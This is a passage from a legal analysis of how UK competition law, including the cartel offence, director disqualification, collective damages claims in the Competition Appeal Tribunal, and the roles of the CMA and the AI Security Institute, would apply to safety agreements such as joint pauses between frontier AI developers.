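Under section 188A, nobody commits the offence if the arrangements provide for customers to receive certain information before they agree to buy the affected product. The information must include the names of the companies, the products concerned, and enough detail to show why the arrangements might otherwise be criminal. The CMA would not accept a vague disclaimer in the terms of service.

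The companies can instead publish the same information before they implement the agreement. The *Enterprise Act 2002 (Publishing of Relevant Information under section 188A) Order 2014* requires one advertisement in the London, Edinburgh or Belfast Gazette, which are official journals for public notices. The requirement concerns where the information is published, not how many people read it, so a blog post would not be enough.

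For a pause, publishing a notice works better than telling customers, because a model held back indefinitely may never have any customers. The notice need not describe the dangerous ability or explain how to trigger it. Developers should write the duty to publish into the agreement itself, because the exclusion depends on what the arrangements provide for.

The cartel offence also excludes agreements made to comply with a legal requirement, which has the same meaning here as in the Competition Act. A public policy exclusion order would not normally count as one, because it permits companies to cooperate but does not require them to. It would be strange for the CMA to prosecute somebody for an agreement that a minister had approved, but developers relying on an order should still publish a Gazette notice.

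The prosecution has to prove that the exclusions for disclosure do not apply, according to the explanatory notes to the *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013*. If it succeeds, an executive can still escape conviction by proving any one of three defences on the balance of probabilities:

- When making the agreement, the executive did not intend to conceal its nature from customers at all times before they bought the product.
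- When making the agreement, the executive did not intend to conceal its nature from the CMA.
- Before making the agreement, the executive took reasonable steps to disclose its nature to professional legal advisers in order to get their advice.

The Act does not expressly require the lawyers to have approved the agreement. The CMA accepts that they can be in-house lawyers, and probably lawyers with an equivalent foreign qualification, but it expects a genuine attempt to get advice.

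The exclusions for disclosure let people avoid prosecution even for an ordinary price-fixing cartel, as long as they publicise it. Few price-fixing cartels could survive the publicity, but a safety agreement could, and might benefit from it.

Whether executives could be prosecuted over a 90-day pause depends partly on how openly the developers agree it. If the developers publish the agreement, advertise it in the London Gazette before it starts, and send the CMA a copy, their executives do not commit the offence, and would have at least one good defence if the notice turned out to be defective. If the chief executives instead agree the same pause by telephone and each tells customers that technical problems have delayed the launch, they have no defence unless they took legal advice first, even though customers wait just as long. The CMA also treats concealment and misrepresentation as reasons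 to prosecute.

Being open about an agreement does not protect the companies in the same way. A Gazette notice would give the CMA good evidence that the agreement existed, and according to the guidance, the CMA can still take civil action over an agreement it has been told about.

### Would a section 9 exemption be a defence?

The offence does not refer to section 9, so an executive could in theory go to prison for an agreement that was lawful for the companies. CMS Law-Now's *Businessmen acquitted of cartel offence* (2015) warned that the new offence might cover arrangements that companies could justify under the civil rules.

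The Court of Appeal's *IB v R* (2009) is the closest authority. An executive accused of price-fixing argued that, under EU law, only the designated competition authority could punish such conduct. The court disagreed, because a trial under section 188 does not decide whether the agreement itself breaks competition law. The judges accepted that the government had not wanted to criminalise agreements that competition law allowed, but said this was of very limited help in interpreting the Act. They thought a conflict was unlikely and left the criminal courts to resolve any conflicts case by case.

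A conflict is somewhat more likely now. In 2009 the prosecution still had to prove dishonesty, and the judges said a defendant's beliefs about whether the agreement was valid might be relevant. They also relied on the direct application of EU competition law in English courts, which ended with Brexit.

Section 9 could still influence the CMA's decision on whether to prosecute. The CMA's guidance describes the cartels the offence targets as having no "countervailing customer benefits", so good evidence of such benefits should count against a prosecution. If an executive asked a lawyer about the exemption before making the agreement, that request could itself support the third defence.

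### How often do prosecutions succeed?

In a 2015 speech, *Stephen Blake on the UK steel tanks criminal cartel case*, the head of the CMA's cartels group said that ten criminal investigations in twelve years had led to only three prosecutions. The CMA's *Supply of precast concrete drainage products* records a fourth prosecution after that. The sentences given below for the marine hose case come from the Office of Fair Trading's *Marine hose* (2008).

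| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Marine hoses, 2008 | Three men pleaded guilty and received between 20 months and two and a half years in prison, after appeals |
| Airline fuel surcharges, 2010 | The trial of four current and former British Airways directors collapsed after a large number of new documents came to light |
| Steel water tanks, 2015 | One man pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence of six months; a jury acquitted two others |
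| Concrete drainage products, 2017 | One man pleaded guilty and received a suspended sentence of two years |

All five people convicted in these cases had pleaded guilty. In the water tanks trial, the only dispute was whether the defendants had been dishonest. The two men acquitted had argued that they wanted to preserve jobs and had not benefited personally. An AI executive could make a similar argument about safety, but it would no longer be relevant to guilt.

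All four cases concerned the old offence. The Competition Law Association's *United Kingdom National Report* (2018) found that nobody had been prosecuted under the new one, and there is little sign that this has changed. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) counts two convictions in bid-rigging cases since 2014, the same number that the CMA's *Cartels in construction* (2021) gave for the water tanks and drainage cases. It would be surprising if prosecutors chose a publicly announced safety agreement for the first trial under the new offence.

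A secret pause would be riskier, partly because one of the participants might report it. The CMA's *Being first to apply for leniency matters more than ever* (2025) says that only the first company to come forward before an investigation begins is guaranteed immunity, which covers prosecution and director disqualification as well as fines. A developer that regretted joining could therefore report the pause to protect its own cooperating executives, which would put executives at the other developers at risk of prosecution.

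### Disqualification is more likely than prison

Under the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, a court must disqualify a director if the company has broken competition law and the director's conduct makes them unfit to manage a company. The ban can last up to 15 years. According to Le Croy and Whish, it can apply to directors who should have known about the infringement as well as those who did.

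The CMA does not need to prove a crime, and the infringement can be any breach of Chapter I, including a careless exchange of launch dates. A Gazette notice is no defence here. But Section 9 protects directors, because a company whose agreement is exempt has not broken the law.

The CMA secured its first disqualification of a director in 2016, according to Freshfields' *The CMA is sending clear warning shots to UK directors*. Two former directors of the concrete supplier FP McCann later accepted bans of 11 and 12 years, the longest until then. Legal 500's *United Kingdom Cartels*, a 2026 guide for lawyers, says 24 directors have been disqualified since 2013. The CMA's 2026 paper attributes 14 disqualifications to bid-rigging cases. In one of those cases, over demolition contracts, four directors received bans totalling nearly 25 years.

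Many directors accept a ban without going to court. Others ask a judge for permission to keep managing a company, but the High Court refused one such request in February 2024.

The court must decide whether a director is unfit, so one who had supported a public safety agreement on legal advice would have a much better case than one who had rigged bids. A ban could end the career of a director at a London AI company, but the head of a Californian developer could probably keep that job and give up only a seat on the board of its British subsidiary.

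## Could customers claim damages?

Subscribers have already sued AI developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down, though only in the United States. British customers could bring a similar claim in the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT). If the developers had openly signed a joint pause, the customers could easily prove the agreement, but they would struggle to prove what they had lost and to pay for the case.

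### The American case

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers (*Buist v. Anthropic*). Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that they make a single claim under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict trade. They want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

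The plaintiffs say the companies reached their agreement mostly in public, when Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, the day it appeared. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. No court has ruled on these allegations.

Subscription prices did not rise, but the plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for ongoing improvements as well as for the current model, so they get less for their money if improvements slow and the price stays the same. They call the difference a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected the products on sale, but say it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

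The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says AI companies illegally agreed on slowdown* (2026). Their lead lawyer argues that private agreements between profit-making companies should not control AI safety.

The companies did not immediately comment on the lawsuit. Their formal responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December 2026, so the case is still at an early stage.

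### How a claim would work in the CAT

Section 47B of the Competition Act 1998 lets one representative bring "collective proceedings" in the Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT) for a class of people or businesses. The representative does not have to be a customer, so a consumer group or an academic could act for AI subscribers.

The CAT must first certify the claim. It considers whether it would be just and reasonable for the proposed representative to act for the class, and whether the claims raise similar issues and are suitable for collective proceedings. In *Riefa v Apple*, the CAT rejected the proposed representative because it doubted her independence and her understanding of the case's funding, according to BCLP's *Swifter and Simpler* (2026).

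The CAT also decides whether the claim is "opt-in" or "opt-out". An opt-out claim automatically includes every class member based in the UK who does not ask to leave. AI subscribers would need this kind, because few people would sign up to recover a few pounds. It would also include subscribers who supported the pause, unless they asked to leave. Legal Futures' *UK class actions have three-quarters of a billion members* (2026) reports that opt-out claims had more than 750 million class members by the end of 2025. This total is about eleven times the UK population because one person can belong to many classes.

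The strength of a claim used to matter little at certification, but in *Evans v Barclays* (2025) the UK Supreme Court emphasised that the CAT should consider it when deciding whether to allow an opt-out claim. Macfarlanes' *Apple fails in bid to decertify collective proceedings* describes how Apple relied on *Evans* in a failed attempt to end a certified claim by app developers. A claim about a signed pause would probably look strong enough, but one based on a few approving posts by chief executives might not.

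#### Proving the infringement

If the CMA has found that an agreement broke the law, its decision binds the CAT once any appeals are over. Customers can then bring a "follow-on" claim, in which they need to prove only that the infringement caused them loss. Without such a decision, they must bring a "stand-alone" claim and prove the infringement as well.

The first British claim about an AI safety agreement would probably be stand-alone, since the CMA has made no decision on such an agreement. The Gazette notice that protects executives from prosecution would also help customers, who could learn from it who had agreed to what. The developers would then have to justify the agreement, for example under section 9.

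Even if the CAT classed the pause as a restriction by object, customers would still have to address its effects to recover damages. Schedule 8A to the Act presumes that a cartel caused loss unless the defendants prove otherwise, and a joint pause might count as a cartel for this purpose. But the Schedule does not presume any particular amount of loss.

### What a claim might be worth

Suppose that 10 million people in the UK pay £20 a month for AI subscriptions, and that an unlawful pause makes those subscriptions worth 5% less for six months. On these invented figures, subscribers would pay £1.2 billion over the six months and lose 5% of that, which is £60 million in total or £6 each.

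The CAT could award the £60 million as a single sum without calculating each person's loss. Damages in collective proceedings can only compensate for loss, so it could not triple the award as an American court would. In principle, customers could recover the whole amount from any one of the developers, which would then have to seek contributions from the others.

A £60 million claim is probably too small to attract funding. Claimants often budget £20 million or more for a case, so they depend on litigation funders, which pay the costs in return for a share of any winnings. Respondents to a government review said that a claim now needs to be worth about £500 million to attract a funder, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. The claim in this example would be worth that much if the subscriptions lost about 42% of their value for six months,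 or 5% for more than four years.

Including business customers could make the claim larger, because many spend far more than £20 a month. But a software company that built its product around a model it expected has suffered a different kind of loss from that of a student who wanted better essay feedback, so it would be harder to put them in one class. A business with a large loss could sue separately.

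An opponent of the pause may want an injunction more than damages. The CAT can grant one in cases from England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so a customer or an excluded start-up could try to stop the pause while it was still in force. For developers that had paused because a model was dangerous, losing that case could be much worse than paying £60 million.

### Why a delay is harder to prove than an overcharge

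*Kent v Apple* shows how the CAT calculates an overcharge. Rachael Kent, an academic, sued Apple for abusing its dominant position through the commission it charges app developers. Apple's actual commission and sales were on record, so the CAT mainly had to decide what commission Apple would have charged in a competitive market. It chose 10% for in-app payment services, where Apple had charged up to about 30%, according to Hausfeld's *Key takeaways from the historic Dr. Kent vs Apple judgment*. It then estimated that developers had passed half the overcharge on to consumers. Damages and interest came to about £1.5 billion.

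AI subscribers would have no such price to start from, because the product they would compare theirs with was never sold.

Customers would first have to show that the better model would have arrived sooner without the agreement. Developers also delay models for other reasons, such as finding a fault or running short of computing power. A delay caused by the agreement would be easiest to prove for a finished model with a launch date in the company's internal plans. Under a capability cap, nobody may know whether the developers could have built models above the cap.

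The subscribers would also have to show that the £20 plan would have included the model, since the developer might have reserved it for a more expensive plan. They would then need to estimate how much six months of access would have been worth. A programmer might have saved hours every week, while somebody who mostly asks for recipes might not have noticed the difference.

Developers could point to gains that offset the loss. If the pause stopped them competing on capability and they cut the monthly price from £20 to £18 instead, each subscriber would save £2 a month and lose only £1. They might also argue that the pause had prevented a cyberattack on some of the same customers, though this would be as hard to prove as it is under section 9.

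The customers would have some useful evidence. They could compare the prices of plans that offer the newest model with those of plans that offer an older one, or count how many subscribers switch when a rival releases something better. They could also obtain the developers' forecasts of how much revenue they would lose from a delay.

The CAT does not demand precision either. It acknowledged that part of its assessment in *Kent* relied on "informed guesswork", according to MacRumors' *Apple Appeals $1.8 Billion UK Antitrust Ruling Over App Store Fees* (2025). This would help subscribers who had clearly lost something but could not say exactly how much, though it would help much less if the developers could show that the model would have been late anyway.

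### How long claims take and what customers receive

Kent filed her claim in May 2021, and the CAT ruled in favour of her class of around 36 million people in October 2025. This was the first award of damages in collective proceedings (Macfarlanes, *Competition Appeal Tribunal makes first damages award under collective proceedings regime*). Apple has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, where the hearing was due between the end of November 2026 and late March 2027 (Zekaria, 2026, *Apple allowed UK appeal bid to challenge court loss*).

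*Merricks v Mastercard* went badly for the customers even though it was a follow-on claim. The European Commission had already found Mastercard's cross-border card fees unlawful when Walter Merricks sued in 2016 on behalf of about 46 million people. He originally valued the claim at about £14 billion, but he settled for £200 million, about 1.4% of that, after the CAT rejected his main argument that the cross-border fees had pushed up the fees charged within the UK. The CAT approved the settlement in 2025. His funder, Innsworth, opposed it and then challenged in court how the CAT had divided the money.

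Even if a claim settles, customers may receive very little. In *Gutmann v SSWT*, a claim about train fares, fewer than 1% of the class collected any money. BCLP puts their total at about £216,000, while more than £10 million went to others with a stake in the case. AI subscribers might do better because developers could credit their accounts directly.

Other settlements have been larger or easier to distribute. In September 2026 the CAT approved Google's £260 million settlement with UK app developers, a record according to Law360's *Google Wins Approval For £260M Deal To End App-Fee Claim*. That month it also backed a plan to distribute £56 million from a claim over a price-fixing cartel in vehicle shipping, according to Law360's *CAT Says £56M Cartel Distribution Plan Maximizes Take-Up*. The £56 million is close to the £60 million in the AI example, so claims of that size can produce a settlement.

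### What the government plans to change

The Department for Business and Trade began reviewing opt-out claims in August 2025. It published proposals on 17 July 2026 and asked for responses by 25 September. It thinks the CAT certifies these claims too easily, but it does not propose to abolish them or to extend them beyond competition law.

Under the proposals, the CAT would examine the merits of each claim more closely, weigh its costs against what the class might receive, and check that there was enough evidence to calculate damages for the class. A claim worth £6 a person, for a model that was never released, could fail all three tests.

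The proposals on funding would help claimants. In *PACCAR* (2023), the Supreme Court decided that an agreement giving a funder a percentage of the damages is a "damages-based agreement", which the law bans in opt-out claims. Funders now usually ask for a multiple of what they invested. The Court of Appeal accepted this in 2025, according to Pinsent Masons, but a multiple ties the funder's return more to the cost of the case than to its success. The department wants to lift the ban, partly so that smaller claims can find funding.

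Large claims are also hard to fund. In October 2026 a consumer group had to withdraw part of a $3 billion claim against Apple over cloud storage, as Law360's *Consumer Group Drops Part Of $3B Apple Claim Over Funding* reports.

The department also asked whether the first company to report a cartel, before any investigation begins, should be immune from damages. At present, reporting a secret pause can protect a developer from fines but not from its customers' claims for damages. Immunity from damages as well would give each developer another reason to report the others.

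The government separately promised in December 2025 to reverse the effect of *PACCAR*, but the King's Speech the following May included no bill to do so. In September 2026 the justice minister Lord Lemos told the House of Lords that the government would legislate "when parliamentary time allows" (Rose, 2026, *Still no timescale on litigation funding reform, minister admits*). The Global Legal Post's *A new direction for UK collective actions?* doubts that Andy Burnham's new government will prioritise the wider review either.

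### Which protections would defeat a claim

Customers could still claim damages from the developers if the CMA decided not to investigate. The CMA has a limited budget and chooses its cases, so it may decline to investigate an agreement without deciding that it is lawful. When the government proposed opt-out claims in *Private Actions in Competition Law*, it gave the authorities' limited resources as a reason for letting consumers sue. The Act makes the CMA's infringement decisions binding on the CAT, but has no equivalent rule for a decision not to open a case. An informal assurance from the CMA does not bind the CAT either.

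The developers would defeat the claim by showing that the agreement was lawful, either because it did not restrict competition or because an exemption or exclusion covered it. For example, a public policy exclusion order would defeat a claim under Chapter I even if customers could prove they had lost money.

The developers may need to keep their evidence for years. Customers normally have six years to sue, or five in Scotland, and the period starts only once the infringement has ended and the customer knows, or should know, enough to bring a claim. A developer that joined a 90-day pause in 2027 might therefore have to prove in 2033 that a 60-day pause would not have been enough.

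## What roles do the CMA and the AI Security Institute play?

The CMA enforces competition law against AI developers, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests their models for serious risks. AISI cannot exempt a safety agreement from the Competition Act. An agreement the CMA considers lawful may still not make AI safer. Ministers have asked developers to work with AISI on safety, but this does not change what competition law allows.

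### The CMA's review of foundation models

In May 2023 the CMA began reviewing the market for "foundation models", AI systems with broad abilities that companies can adapt to many purposes. It published its first report that September, after hearing from more than 70 developers, business users, academics and others. According to the CMA's press release, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*, the main long-term worry was that a handful of companies would use the technology to gain or entrench market power. The CMA excluded security, copyright and data protection from the review.

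The CMA was more worried by April 2024, when it published an update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024). It had found more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia, and it saw three risks:

- Companies that control computing power, data or expertise may keep them from rivals.
- Companies that are already powerful in other markets may steer customers towards their own AI models.
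- Partnerships may strengthen or extend the power of the largest companies.

The CMA accepted that independent developers may need commercial partnerships to succeed, but it listed features that would increase its concern. These include highly capable models and one partner gaining influence over how the other develops its models, particularly if the two exchange information. A joint pause could have all of these features, although the list was meant for commercial partnerships.

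Some of the likely parties to a safety agreement already have financial ties to each other. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. An investor loses less from the success of a company it has invested in than an ordinary rival would, so the CMA would have reason to consider these ties when assessing an agreement between them to pause.

### Would a safety agreement fit the CMA's principles?

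The CMA proposed seven principles for the market in 2023 and confirmed six in 2024. It dropped "flexibility" as a separate principle, and "choice" now covers the freedom to switch between models. Burges Salmon's *Competition and Markets Authority releases strategic update* notes that the CMA restated the principles in its wider AI strategy that year.

The CMA did not write the principles with safety agreements in mind, so the last two columns of this table are inferences.

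| Principle | What the CMA wants | A safety agreement that would help | A safety agreement that would conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers can get data, computing power and expertise without undue restriction | Shared testing tools that any developer can use | Refusing computing power to developers outside the agreement |
| Diversity | A lasting range of models and business models, both open and closed | Joint research on making downloadable models safer | A standard that only closed models can meet |
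| Choice | Customers can choose how they use models, and can switch | Test results that customers can compare | A cap that keeps better models off the market |
| Fair dealing | The best products win, without anti-competitive bundling or self-preferencing | Certification on the same terms for everyone | A certificate available only to customers of the members' cloud services |
| Transparency | Businesses and consumers learn about the risks and limits of models | A common format for reporting failed tests | A promise not to publish safety scores |
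| Accountability | Each company takes responsibility for what it controls | Shared methods for finding dangerous faults | A rule that nobody need do more than pass the common test |

Joint research (Agreement A), incident reports (Agreement B) and a voluntary version of the common standard (Agreement C) would generally fit the principles. A joint pause or capability cap (Agreement D) would fit badly, because the CMA called it essential to preserve "fully independent, competing offerings between different model developers", and developers that pause together are not making one of their most important decisions independently.

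The CMA urges companies to follow the principles, but they are not law. Ignoring one does not necessarily breach the Competition Act, and an agreement can still be unlawful even if the companies making it follow all six. The principles are most useful as a guide to what the CMA might look for when it examines an AI agreement.

### What the review says about safety

In its 2024 update, the CMA said safety was "not directly within" its remit, but it wanted to take part in the debate where safety policy affected competition. It warned mainly that rules could be so burdensome that only the larger companies could comply, which could keep out smaller companies and those with disruptive business models.

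This warning was about government policy, but it applies with more force to a standard that the largest developers write themselves, because they have a commercial reason to make it expensive. Suppose a safety test costs £20 million. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning £20 billion, but half for a start-up earning £40 million. Even if the large companies chose the test for good reasons, it would protect them from competition from the start-up. Much of this problem would disappear if the government paid for the tests or charged according to a company's size.

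The CMA also wanted open-source models to remain available. In the longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024), it recorded a disagreement about their safety. One developer said that criminals can remove the safeguards from an open model and run it where nobody can monitor them. Another contributor replied that openness lets outsiders find and report faults. The CMA concluded that both open and closed models carry risks and need effective safeguards, so developers could not cite the review to support a standard that excluded open models.

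The CMA thinks that competition can make AI safer. If businesses can choose between several developers, each developer has a reason to make its models more accurate, reliable and safe. "Pacing the Frontier" raises the opposite concern, that competition makes developers less careful.

Both arguments can be right about different risks. A bank will leave a developer whose model keeps inventing figures, so competition encourages accuracy. The bank has much less reason to leave if the model could help someone attack a hospital. The CMA's 2024 discussion of consumer harm was mostly about problems such as misleading answers and fake reviews, which often harm the customer. It offers little guidance on risks that mainly affect other people.

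The technical report also contains some support for cooperation. One contributor told the CMA that effective competition needs standard benchmarks, which are hard and expensive to build and which companies may have no incentive to share. The contributor saw a role for government and independent bodies. A shared benchmark for dangerous abilities could therefore help competition as well as safety, if every developer could use it and publish its own score.

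### The inquiries into AI partnerships

The CMA used its merger powers to examine several of the partnerships it was worried about. It can investigate a deal as a merger only if one company gains a new level of control over another. The lowest level is "material influence" over the other company's policy, followed by de facto control (control in practice) and then legal control. The deal must also meet a test based on UK turnover or market share.

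| Partnership | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | Not a merger, May 2024 | Microsoft had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | Cleared, September 2024 | Hiring most of Inflection's team counted as a merger but did not threaten competition enough |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Not a merger, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
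| Google and Anthropic | Not a merger, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger, March 2025 | Microsoft had not moved from material influence to de facto control |

The last inquiry, into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, was the slowest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023 and announced its decision almost 15 months later, according to its official page, *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. The companies' relationship kept changing in the meantime. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* explains that the CMA thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it had to decide whether Microsoft had since gained more control.

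None of these decisions approved a partnership under Chapter I. The CMA said its decision on Microsoft and OpenAI was not a finding that the partnership raised no competition concerns, in a statement quoted in Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

The decision may even make Chapter I more relevant to the two companies. If Microsoft does not control OpenAI, they are probably separate undertakings, and a promise between them to delay a model would be an agreement that Chapter I covers. (The tests for control in merger law and for a single undertaking are similar but not identical.)

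### What AISI is, and what it can demand

Rishi Sunak's government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a change meant to emphasise risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It studies what advanced models can do, evaluates them before release, and develops ways to reduce the risks. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits these evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, and counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

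The CMA has statutory powers to demand documents and impose fines. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was not created by an Act of Parliament and has no statutory powers, so it cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and some also do research with it. Google DeepMind, for example, has a memorandum of understanding with AISI on research. Such an arrangement between one developer and the government raises few problems under Chapter I, because it does not coordinate the developer's conduct with a rival's. If a second developer joined the same project, the two would have to consider whether their dealings with each other complied with Chapter I.

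#### A difficult autumn

AISI's voluntary access to models proved unreliable in 2026. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that in early September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had released a model without doing so. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

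The companies may not have been free to choose. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing The Telegraph, reports that in October the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Developers drafting a safety agreement that relies on AISI's tests should therefore decide in advance what happens if AISI cannot get a model. Otherwise, a developer that has promised to wait for AISI's approval could be left waiting because another government has forbidden the test.

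#### AISI's new home

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to which AISI belonged. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in the public sector (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government directs the overall strategy. In September the government appointed Jade Leung both vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

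The move brings AISI closer to the Prime Minister but gives it no new legal powers. Business policy remains in a different department, now called the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. In practice, the business secretary makes public policy exclusion orders, so developers that had convinced AISI and the Taskforce that a joint pause was needed would still have to convince that department.

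### Neither body can approve an agreement for the other

The CMA could find that a common safety standard unlawfully restricted competition even if AISI had endorsed it. The endorsement would be evidence about the standard's benefits, and might be good evidence, because AISI has technical knowledge and does not profit from delaying anyone's model. However, Network Rail lost *Achilles* even though the Chief Inspector of Railways supported its case.

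The same limit applies to AISI's warnings about risk. In a letter to Burnham on 29 November 2026, AISI wrote that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read the passage to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

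Developers could use the letter to show that someone else takes the danger seriously, but it would not show that a particular pause reduces the danger. An opponent could even use the letter against them, because the developers will struggle to prove what a 90-day pause would achieve if nobody knows whether the safety methods work.

The CMA's approval could not replace AISI's. The CMA might decide that a testing agreement did not harm competition, even if the tests were useless. A developer that advertised such a decision as proof of safety would be misleading its customers.

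#### Is there a formal link?

The CMA cooperates with other regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In April 2024 the forum opened a hub where companies with new products could get free, informal advice from the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Financial Conduct Authority (JD Supra, *The UK’s CMA and AI Foundation Models*, 2024). AISI was not one of the advisers, and the hub was due to take applications only until April 2025.

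Neither the CMA's 2024 update nor the Cabinet Office's account of AISI's move describes a formal link between the two bodies, but they can talk to each other without one. The CMA could ask AISI whether a milder safeguard would work as well, since questions like this decide whether a restriction is indispensable. A quick way to consult AISI would be valuable, because a CMA case officer is unlikely to know whether a biological-weapons test needs 30 days or 60.

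### Could AISI collect incident reports?

If developers sent the reports in Agreement B to AISI instead of to one another, the legal position would improve considerably. AISI does not compete with the developers. It carries out public research and does not sell AI models, so it is probably not an undertaking. If so, a developer's report to it would not be an agreement between undertakings. Each developer could decide on its own to report, so they might not need Agreement B at all.

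The risk returns when information leaves AISI. Suppose Anthropic reports that an unreleased model can break into company networks without help, and that it has postponed the launch until March. AISI could respond in several ways:

- It could run the same test on models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and tell each company only its own result. Neither would learn anything about Anthropic.
- It could warn every developer about the dangerous ability and explain how to test for it, without naming Anthropic or mentioning a date. This should usually be safe, although with so few frontier developers the others might guess the source.
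- It could tell OpenAI that Anthropic will not launch before March. This would remove as much uncertainty as a telephone call between the two companies.

Passing information through AISI would not protect the companies in the last case, because the rules on sharing information through a third party would still apply. AISI should therefore collect launch dates only when it needs them to schedule tests, and keep them from staff who brief other developers.

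The first response is the best for competition and probably for safety too, since AISI would check the other models itself instead of relying on their developers to act on a warning. An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could do this only if its members trusted it with their unreleased models. But AISI can test only the models it has access to. If it had received Anthropic's report in September 2026 without access to OpenAI's newest model, it would have had to send a general warning and hope that OpenAI ran the test.

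Developers may also worry about confidentiality, because AISI is part of a government department and anyone can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act's exemptions for trade secrets, information given in confidence and national security should cover most sensitive reports, but developers would be wise to agree with AISI at the start how it will handle such reports.

### Why official encouragement is not an exemption

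On 30 November 2026 Burnham asked AI companies to be open about risks and to work with AISI on new standards. A company can do both without agreeing anything with a rival. If several companies took his request as permission to promise one another to delay their models, Chapter I would still apply, as it did to the insurance industry's self-regulator in 2001 despite encouragement from ministers.

The EU Court of Justice held in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003) that companies are not responsible for anti-competitive conduct that national law requires of them. If the law only encourages the conduct or makes it easier, they remain responsible, though an authority may take the encouragement into account when it sets a fine. UK courts must normally still follow this ruling. A minister's speech or request is weaker than a statute that encourages conduct, so it would give developers even less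 protection.

Encouragement could support a claim that the developers had a legitimate aim and make a secret commercial motive less plausible. But ministers who want developers to rely on their support can make an exclusion order or ask Parliament to legislate.

Developers need to take the same care at AISI meetings as at any other meeting. If they come to comment on a draft standard and stay behind to discuss when each will adopt it, the government's invitation will not be a defence.

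### What ministers plan to do

Ministers promised in July 2024 to legislate for the companies building the most powerful models, but campaigners were still calling for an AI bill in November 2026. The government's latest plans rely mostly on international agreement. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
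- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" along these lines during Britain's presidency in 2027. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier models and defending against cyberattacks.

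A G20 compact would probably be a political declaration, which would not exclude developers' agreements from Chapter I. Standards published by AISI could be more useful, because developers who each decide alone to follow a standard have made no agreement with one another. This would give the public many of the benefits of Agreement C with much less legal risk, although no developer could be sure that its rivals would keep to the standard.

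The government also intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens cyber security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the rules would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This might include an attack on a data centre where a developer trains its models. But the bill is a poor substitute for a duty to report dangerous models, because a developer that finds a dangerous ability in its own model has not found an attack on anyone's systems.

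Parliament could require frontier developers to report specified incidents to AISI and to let it test their models. Each developer would then comply separately, without needing an agreement with its rivals or an exemption from competition law. AISI would no longer depend on goodwill, and a developer that reported a fault promptly would not be at a disadvantage against a rival that kept quiet. However, a duty to report would not authorise a joint pause.

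## What does the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act change?

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* creates no exemption for safety agreements between AI developers, and it makes such agreements easier for the CMA to investigate. It extended Chapter I to more agreements made abroad and gave the CMA stronger powers to obtain evidence. It also introduced special rules for the largest digital companies and let the CMA fine businesses that mislead consumers. A developer's public promise about safety can therefore have legal consequences even if the developer has no agreement with its rivals.

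### Agreements made abroad

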